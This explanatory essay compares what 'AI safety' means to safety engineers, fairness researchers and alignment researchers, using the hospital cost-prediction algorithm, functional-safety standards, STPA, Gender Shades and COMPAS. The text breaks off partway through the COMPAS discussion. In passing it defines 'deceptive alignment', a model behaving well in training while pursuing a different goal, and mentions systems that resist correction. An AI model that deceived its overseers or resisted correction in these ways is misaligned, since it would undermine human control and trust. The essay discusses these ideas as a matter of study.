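# What "AI safety" means to engineers, ethicists and alignment researchers

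## One phrase, three communities

"AI safety" is the usual name for research and engineering that aim to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Three communities use the name for different work. Safety engineers, using methods from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, find, reduce and document the ways an engineered system can hurt people or damage things. An ethics community studies fairness, accountability and transparency in automated decisions, including who gets a loan or job interview, on what grounds, and with what chance of contesting the outcome. The alignment community wants advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend for it and to stay under human control. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report that there is no consensus on which topics belong to the field, even though grant-makers now treat it as a funding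 area and its leading figures have growing influence with policymakers.

A piece of American hospital software gives all three communities something to work on.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals and insurers use software to choose who gets a place. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this kind. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted at the time that the paper did not name the product or its developer. By industry estimates, similar tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

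The product was a *machine-learning model*, a program that learns from past examples how to turn inputs into a prediction, instead of following rules somebody wrote. Its inputs were each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, taken from a year of insurance claims. The developer left race out. The model's target, the outcome it learned to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Using cost to stand in for need was common and defensible. Sicker patients cost more on average, the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

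The researchers obtained scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. A score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's doctor, who could recommend enrolment. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

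Spending, however, was nearly equal. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. So the model predicted costs well, and about equally well for both groups. The problem was that it had been assigned to predict costs. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Citing earlier research, the paper attributes this gap to barriers such as transport and working hours, to discrimination, and to mistrust of the health system. It concludes that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

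*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports in its abstract that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5%, the study's best-known number, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on illnesses that actually occurred, information that no model would have in advance. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the effect was smaller but still large. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The 46.5% is best read as a measure of how big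 the disparity was, and the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% as what a better target could achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same thing. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### One fault, three descriptions

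To a safety engineer, the software met its specification, but the specification contained a flawed requirement that endangers patients.

Engineers use some everyday words in fixed senses. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, in the 2014 wording of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in the oil-drilling industry's lexicon, reproduces that wording. The older wording, still in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), has "physical injury", so the 2014 definition is slightly broader. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare disaster and a frequent minor injury can both rank as serious. *Safety*, in the ISO/IEC (1990) edition of the guide, means freedom from *unacceptable*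 risk, so a system can count as safe even though some risk remains.

In those terms, the hazard is a very sick patient with a low score, and the harm is the complication that a programme nurse might have caught. The study also uses clinical research done elsewhere to make a rough estimate of severity. It calculates that the gap in blood pressure between Black and White patients with the same score implies a 7.6% difference in deaths from all causes, and the gap in blood sugar a 30% difference.

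*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out the usual next steps: eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe, then have a named "risk owner" decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Changing the target belongs to the first step. Having doctors review cases above the 55th percentile belongs to the second, and it turned out to be a weak safeguard. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, while Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that enrolment by score alone would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A risk owner would have to decide whether to accept something like the 7,758 excess conditions that remained after the manufacturer's trial repair.

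The ethics community describes the same fault as racial discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020) open *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* with this case, explaining that Black patients' costs were lower because systemic racism had impeded their access to treatment, and that the algorithm treated lower costs as a sign of better health. On this view, ranking a Black patient below an equally sick White one is wrong whether or not anyone's health then gets worse. Leaving race out of the data did not prevent this, because spending already reflected unequal treatment. Kusner and Loftus call for more than a new target. They want developers to trace the causes of a disparity, work with the people whom the decisions affect, and recognise that some problems should not go to an algorithm at all. Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product "touches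 a real patient". The case has since been used to test such audits. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, to check whether a tool can identify the biased target from little data.

Alignment researchers are interested in the gap between a proxy and its purpose. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure "goal misspecification", in which the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for the developer's real goal and the system behaves in ways nobody wanted. The hospitals wanted to find patients in need, but the model predicted which patients would be expensive. More data and computing power would have improved its cost predictions without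 helping the hospitals find the sick patients it missed.

That last point is why the alignment community cares about proxies in general. Its main concern is with more capable systems, above all *general-purpose models*, which people can put to many uses that the maker never specified. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the familiar example. The most extreme concern is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The hospital algorithm was far from posing such a risk, since it did one job, could not act on its own, and did not resist when its makers changed the target. It is good evidence that a reasonable-looking proxy can go wrong for years without anyone noticing, but it provides no evidence about whether a capable system would resist correction.

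The engineering and alignment descriptions are close enough to suggest a shared method, but Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, question alignment research that restricts itself to catastrophes. One influential paper defines these as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues count goal misspecification as a well-established hazard, and they ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazard only when it crosses that line, and who decides. The hospital algorithm is a hard case because Obermeyer's team did not estimate how many deaths it contributed to, so their data cannot place it on either side. The engineering formula, which combines likelihood with severity, has difficulty with existential catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of one seems to carry infinite severity, and combining likelihood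 with infinity gives little help in ranking hazards.

Health care also makes the overlap look larger than it usually is. If a similar model had set credit limits, the ethics community would still see discrimination and the alignment community would still see a bad proxy. But a safety engineer working from Guide 51 would have no hazard to record, because a wrongly low credit limit is neither an injury nor damage to property.

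### The communities side by side

The table gives the typical case for each community. An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. FAccT is the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. AIES is the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

| Community | Object of study | Harm it fears first | What counts as evidence | Usual remedy | Where it publishes |
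|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | A whole system in a stated use, including its operators | Injury, death, damage to property or the environment | Hazard analyses, tests and failure records, assembled in an assurance case | Redesign, safeguards, monitoring until the system retires | Technical standards, engineering journals, the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium |
| Ethics community | Automated decisions and the institutions that use them | Discrimination, exclusion, loss of privacy | Audits that compare groups, testimony, social and legal analysis | Better data and targets, outside audits, rights of appeal, sometimes no algorithm | FAccT, AIES, law and social-science journals |
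| Alignment community | Advanced AI, both existing models and expected ones | Catastrophe, loss of human control | Experiments on models, tests for dangerous abilities, theoretical argument | Training methods, human oversight, study of models' inner workings | Machine-learning conferences, preprints, company reports, the AI Alignment Forum website |

These boundaries are loose, and many people belong on more than one row. For example, Feakins and colleagues, who come from a safety-engineering institute and a law school, build a safety argument about "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. They presented it at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its authors John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, Arvind Narayanan, who has studied bias in language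 software, and Stuart Russell, a founder of an alignment research centre at Berkeley. The hospital study fits no row especially well. Its authors came from medicine, public health and a business school, and *Science* printed it under "Economics".

Not all of the ethics community's work counts as harm prevention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some of it concerns power and legitimacy, or justice for people whom a system has already harmed. Researchers who study those questions may not want to call their work "safety" at all.

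### Why the name matters

The definition of "AI safety" matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's results. They also affect which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts.

Funding is the simplest example of how the definition matters. A foundation concerned with health-care management paid for the hospital study. A funder that takes "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI would have had a strong reason to pay for it, but a funder that takes the phrase to mean preventing catastrophe would have had little reason to.

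The same issue is harder to avoid in law. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is the engineers' formula almost word for word. This definition covers how to weigh a harm but not which harms to count, and a regulator who asks companies for safety cases will need a list of those harms. Feakins and colleagues leave open who should draw it up.

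Even a broad definition of safety leaves room for argument. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, and they define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Nobody misused the hospital algorithm, but whether it malfunctioned depends on whether it is judged by its target or by its stated purpose. It predicted its target as intended, so a manufacturer who kept records on that basis would have had nothing to report. But its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and it had been failing Black patients all along.

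## Safety as dependable operation in a stated use

Safety engineers try to define what counts as a malfunction before a system runs. They write down what the system is, who will use it and where, and what harm it could cause there, and they later judge the system against that description. By this standard, the same lane-keeping function can be safe on a dry motorway and unsafe on an icy village street.

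The best-known general standard for this work is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), on which the railway, machinery and process industries have built their own standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", a definition that ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces. In practice, "not tolerable" means the same as "unacceptable" in the older Guide 51. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context with the technology of the day, so an engineer can estimate a risk but cannot establish by measurement whether it is tolerable.

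### From hazard to safety case

In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway, Lundteigen teaches the method using equipment such as pressurized chemical reactor vessels.

The engineers first describe the vessel, the chemicals in it, the people who work near it and the mistakes those people could foreseeably make. Then they look for hazards, often by going through the design with prompt words such as "more pressure" or "no flow" and working out what would follow. For example, more pressure could burst the vessel. Next they rate the risk. If they expect the pressure to climb dangerously once in 50 years, and the company will tolerate a fatal burst no more than once in 10,000 years, they have to cut the risk by a factor of 200.

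If a design change cannot remove the hazard, then under the standard, guards and protective devices take priority over information for users. *Functional safety*, the subject of IEC 61508, is the part of safety that depends on the protective systems working correctly. Here the protective system is a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that shuts off the feed. Its safety requirement is to stop the reactor when pressure is high, with at most one failure per 200 demands.

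Software development follows a "V". The left side is a series of documents, each more detailed than the one before. In Lundteigen's example, the sentence "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" becomes, two documents later, a statement that sensor PT-101 sends its reading to channel 5 of a particular input card and that channel 2 of a particular output card sends the command to valve XV-101. On the right side, testers check single modules, then the assembled modules, then the whole system, each against the matching document. An assessor can trace any piece of the software back to the hazard that made it necessary.

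The last step is the assurance case. Its top claim might be that this vessel is acceptably safe for this process at this plant. The engineers split that claim into smaller ones: they have found the hazards, each hazard has a control, and each control works often enough. They keep splitting until they can support each claim directly with evidence, such as a test record or a calculation. British regulators began to require safety cases from offshore operators after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people.

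A safety case can be badly done. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Reliability means consistently doing what the specification requires. A shutdown valve that closes for no reason every month is unreliable and expensive, but it doesn't harm the people near the vessel. A controller that trips at exactly 40 bar for twenty years is perfectly reliable, but it is useless if the vessel bursts at 35 bar. Like that controller, the hospital algorithm reliably met a specification that was wrong.

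Engineers measure safety separately from reliability. The *safe failure fraction* of a device, for example, is the share of its failures that either put the equipment into a safe state or are detected in time for someone to act. A device can break down often and still score well. But a high score only helps if the equipment has a safe state. A reactor can be shut down, but an aircraft at cruising height has no comparable safe state, so its safety depends much more on reliability.

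### Failure rates that no test can show

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, like the reactor shutdown, the grade limits the share of demands on which it may fail, and one failure in 200 falls within SIL 2. For a function that works all the time, such as steering, the grade limits dangerous failures per hour. The table gives these hourly bands and the amount of testing needed to show that a function meets each one.

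| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit at 95% confidence | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

The testing figures assume that dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tester needs a run without dangerous failures that is long enough that a system with a rate of 10⁻⁸ would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. That requires e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05 with λ = 10⁻⁸, so *t* must be at least ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁸, or about 3 × 10⁸ hours, which is roughly 34,000 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test,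 the total rises to about 54,000 years.

Running 10,000 copies at once cuts the calendar time to 3.4 years, provided every copy runs the same software in the stated use and nobody updates it. That condition is hard to meet. Lundteigen discusses a rule of thumb that requires 30 million hours of field experience with a device, and warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the accumulated data.

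Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the highest grades, so the standard also relies on other evidence. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will wear out from the failure rates of its parts, and they can add spares. Lundteigen's vessel needs a SIL 2 shutdown, and the proposed pressure sensor has a safe failure fraction of 85%. Because nobody can foresee all the ways such a complex device might fail, the rules require a second sensor.

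Design mistakes, which include every software fault, are harder to deal with. Use neither creates nor removes them, and the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of a third edition of the software part, acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of such failures. It still allows a manufacturer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the work has met all the standard's requirements. It also forbids a target below 10⁻⁹ an hour for a single system, which it treats as the limit of what fairly complex technology can achieve.

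A figure of 10⁻⁸ for a piece of software therefore reflects how carefully people built it rather than an observed rate. This convention makes the standard's long tables of techniques very important. They grade techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each SIL.

### The row about artificial intelligence

In those tables, the 2010 edition's list of software architecture techniques includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip company Analog Devices, reports that the technique is rated neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at higher levels.

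The title and the neighbouring rows indicate a narrow subject. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), India's unaltered edition of an international report known as TR 5469, reproduces the list. The rows just above cover retrying after a fault and continuing with reduced performance, and the row just below covers reconfiguring a system while it runs. All are ways for a program to cope after something has gone wrong. None of the list's rows covers a trained network that performs the safety function itself. Lundteigen explains the grade "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique, which a manufacturer may still use with a justification.

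Later readers interpreted the row more broadly and more strictly. The Analog Devices post dropped "fault correction" and took the advice to cover AI in general. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) wrote in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that the standard "practically" forbids AI in much critical infrastructure, and Lundteigen herself writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" it. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, instead states in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on the subject.

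KAN is closer to the truth about the wording. The row discouraged one use of AI, and readers turned it into a ban on machine learning. They were still right to be wary, because a companion table lists qualities that AI makes hard to achieve, including correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, understandability and predictable behaviour. A neural network that decides when to brake threatens all of these at least as much as one that repairs faults in the background. An assessor would therefore have had good grounds in the rest of the standard, though not in that row, for refusing such a network at SIL 3.

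### What a trained component lacks

Sovrano and Masetti knew of only one safety standard that allowed AI, ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which grades risks from A to D instead of 1 to 4. It allowed AI only in the sense that it didn't mention it. Five years earlier, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had shown in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that this omission was little help, because machine learning violates assumptions on which the standard's whole method depends.

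The most basic assumption is that somebody can specify what a component should do. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement at the top of the V, but nobody can refine it into complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like. (TR 5469 gives the case of a person in a wheelchair.) Developers instead use a *training set*, a collection of examples from which the program learns. Any such set leaves out some people, postures and weather, and it may contain few dangerous situations because those are rare. Training also can't serve as verification, because the finished model matches its examples more or less by construction, and that is little evidence of how it will perform on the street. An assessor who wants to trace the model's behaviour back to a hazard has a collection of photographs to work from instead of design documents.

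Faults are also harder to find. Engineers can read an ordinary program line by line and point to an error, but what a neural network has learned is stored in a mass of numbers that mean little individually. Salay and colleagues add that retraining a network, even on the same data, can produce a quite different internal structure, so engineers cannot easily reuse an earlier safety assessment. Some errors are normal in any such model, and the researchers thought it unlikely that more or better data alone could make them rare enough at the highest risk grades.

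They also found a gap in ISO 26262's definition of hazard, which covers only harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". A driver who trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road can die without anything malfunctioning.

Their overall judgment was less negative than this list suggests. They argued that a learned component fails as other software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, and that the usual analysis of consequences still works. They reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply to individual units of code. Tests that treat a unit as a closed box carry over unchanged, code walk-throughs need adapting, and a rule about variable names does not apply to a neural network. They also thought machine learning might be the only way to build some functions, because human categories such as "pedestrian" are hard to define by rules.

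Salay and colleagues recommended containing the network's errors. Designers could run several recognisers trained on different data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. They could also check outputs against partial rules, such as that no pedestrian is nine feet tall, or let the network choose only among actions already known to be safe. The researchers advised against training one network to steer directly from raw sensor data, because that leaves no separate components to assess.

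### New standards for learned components

Standards committees have since filled some of these gaps. ISO 21448, published in its full form in 2022, covers harm that arises when a vehicle works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as when low sun blinds a camera. Engineers using it sort driving situations into known and unknown, hazardous and harmless, and try to shrink the hazardous groups. The unknown hazardous group is the hardest to shrink because, as the arithmetic above shows, a rare situation may not turn up in any practical amount of driving.

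UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case and lists what the case must address. Manufacturers can largely choose their own methods. The preface to the 2019 draft warned that conformance did not guarantee a safe vehicle.

TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI across industries and sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology also needs extra methods, which are already available. For Class III, no known set of methods can yet reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

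A second scale classifies uses of the AI, from making decisions inside a safety function (level A1) down to having no influence on one (level D). Class III technology has an accepted route only at level D, where designers have isolated it from the safety function. In practice, this encourages an old arrangement in which a conventional device supervises the AI and overrides it at fixed limits.

In a 2022 article about a draft of the report, KAN objected that the classes depend only on whether a technology complies with functional-safety standards, even though the report was written because those standards fail to deal with AI. Under this scheme, neither the technology's own features nor the danger posed by the whole system affects the class.

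Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objected to the report's account of how AI works. In the wording he quotes, an AI system is a store of knowledge plus an algorithm that consults it, and the algorithm is ordinary software that existing standards can handle. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control after some of the control surfaces failed. The network is part of the controller and its output moves the aircraft, rather than answering queries from a conventional program, so a wrong output is itself dangerous.

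The published clause reads differently from Ladkin's quotation. It divides an AI system into a model and the parameters the model has learned, and separates the parameters from the parts that existing principles can cover. That answers much of his complaint about the diagram. His conclusion that the report does not deal adequately with adaptive control still holds, but for a different reason. At every level where AI could affect a safety function, the classification permits only learning that finishes during development, which excludes adaptive controllers that keep learning in flight.

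For cars, the follow-up is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which explains how ISO 26262 applies to AI systems and has clauses on their architecture and data. British engineers have started from the assurance case. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, proposes ten "pillars" for such a case, including data, human factors, maintenance, and legal and ethical considerations. According to the guide, no agreed norms of good practice exist yet, so manufacturers will have to fill the gap with alternative arguments.

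TR 5469 is only advice. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set binding requirements. It has been split into parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this unfinished work. Its committee decided that the software part would address AI only by referring to outside guidance. The draft scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI has published, covers Class I software, and Class II in combination with TS 22440. The draft of the software part also lists Class III, so the two drafts did not yet match. National committees had until May 2025 to vote on the software part, and the German institute DIN still listed its version as a draft dated September 2026. Sixteen years after the dispute about fault correction, manufacturers who want to put a neural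 network in a safety function have better guidance, but they still have to make much of the safety argument themselves.

### From parts to organisations

The methods described so far mostly start from a function or a component and work out how it could fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that this approach misses many accidents, because a system can kill someone even when every part does what its designers specified.

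Nancy Leveson became known in computing for her investigation, published with Clark Turner in 1993, of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier model, whose hardware interlocks had kept software errors from hurting anyone, but left those interlocks out of the new machine. Without them, faults that had been only a nuisance became lethal. The company's safety analysis had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

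Leveson's school, *system safety*, grew out of American missile and aerospace programmes. Her version of it, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at every level, from a valve controller to a regulator, keep the level below within limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Her method of hazard analysis, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps:

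1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each of those situations could come about.

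Ladkin recounts a crash that shows what this adds. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

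An analyst would find few broken parts, but a control diagram would show problems at three levels: the late braking command, the human operator who failed to step in, and the managers who removed a backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board reached a similar view. It blamed the operator's inattention first, then Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's supervision.

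STPA depends heavily on the analysts who draw its diagrams, and the right diagram is easier to draw after a crash than before one. The method also produces no failure rate, so analysts cannot use it to show that a function reaches SIL 3. Leveson argues that an invented rate is worse than none, and the Therac-25 case supports her. She has similar doubts about safety cases. She warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and says they would do better to look for ways in which it is unsafe. The Nimrod review described much the same failing.

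STPA also allows a wider idea of harm. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas let stakeholders decide which losses count, and the book's examples include leaked private information and damaged reputation alongside death and injury. An analyst could list the wrongly low credit limit, which Guide 51 leaves out, in the first step if the people affected took part and asked for it to be included.

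## Safety as fair and accountable treatment

The ethics community starts with the person who was wrongly given a low credit limit. By its standard, a system is unacceptable if it wrongs people or groups and nobody is accountable, even if the system meets its specification exactly. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and correct it if it was wrong.

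A perfectly accurate system can fall short of this standard. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, Guariglia argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that face recognition is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". Many in the community would not go that far, but they also examine the choices people make when using the software. In South Wales, for example, police officers photograph people with a smartphone and match the faces against custody pictures. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those selected for these checks in 2025, compared with 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The numbers are small, since officers scanned only 271 people, but better matching software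 would not close such a gap because officers choose whom to scan before the software runs.

### Three older traditions

The practice of measuring outcomes by group comes from American civil-rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people immediately began to suspect that their selection tests were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, called a test biased if its predictions for one group were consistently too high or too low. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Robert Guion, who studied hiring, called it unfair discrimination when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job had unequal chances of getting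 it. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer could break the law unintentionally by using a test that disproportionately screened out Black applicants and had no demonstrated connection to the job.

Privacy law contributed the idea that people should be able to see and challenge the information computers hold about them. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department proposed that no organisation should keep secret systems of personal records, and that people should be able to correct records about themselves. The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 also gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

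The third source is science and technology studies, a branch of social science that examines how technologies and institutions shape each other. In a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands," in which dozens of people contribute to a system and each can plausibly say that a failure was somebody else's fault. One of her examples was the Therac-25, which Leveson had studied to learn how control over the machine broke down. Nissenbaum used the case to ask why it was so hard to find anyone to answer for the deaths.

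### Measuring errors by group

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the community's best-known audit, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It began by examining two photo collections that researchers used to assess face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first and 86.2% of the second. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first, so a product could misjudge all of them and still score above 95%.

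The researchers therefore built their own collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the products misclassified, according to *Gender Shades*.

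| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first column could have called its product ready for the market. Splitting the results by gender or skin type alone would also have hidden much of the problem. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group but failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

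To check whether sharper pictures from the European parliaments explained their results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African photographs alone, which were of good and consistent quality and included people of many skin types. On these, Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it got wrong. They did not conclude that skin colour alone was the cause, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data, which none of the companies described.

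In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated systems. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, was at 31.4%. Being named in public seems to have helped, although a before-and-after comparison of so few companies cannot separate the effect of publicity from ordinary technical progress.

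### COMPAS and the vendor's reply

Calling a woman a man is clearly a mistake, but it is harder to agree on which patterns of mistakes are unfair when a decision can cause harm either way. This problem arose with COMPAS, a product of the American company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

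The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table covers the 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants whom the reporters could follow for two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
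|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that the tool was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high score, and among those who reoffended, White defendants were far more likely to have received a low one. Some critics thought 5 was too low a cut-off for a high score, but when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk.

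Northpointe rejected the analysis. It replied that a high score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that COMPAS met this standard, since about six in ten high scorers of either race reoffended. In a related check that supported the company, other researchers found that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

Later work corrected some of the numbers but did not end the dispute. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a data-processing error that had left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the rates in the top line of the table are too high. The error hardly affected the two lines on which ProPublica based its charge.

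### Why both sides could not get what they wanted

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's complaint and Northpointe's defence were two consequences of the same arithmetic. Her result uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people scored high-risk who reoffend.
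- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool scored low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool scored high-risk.

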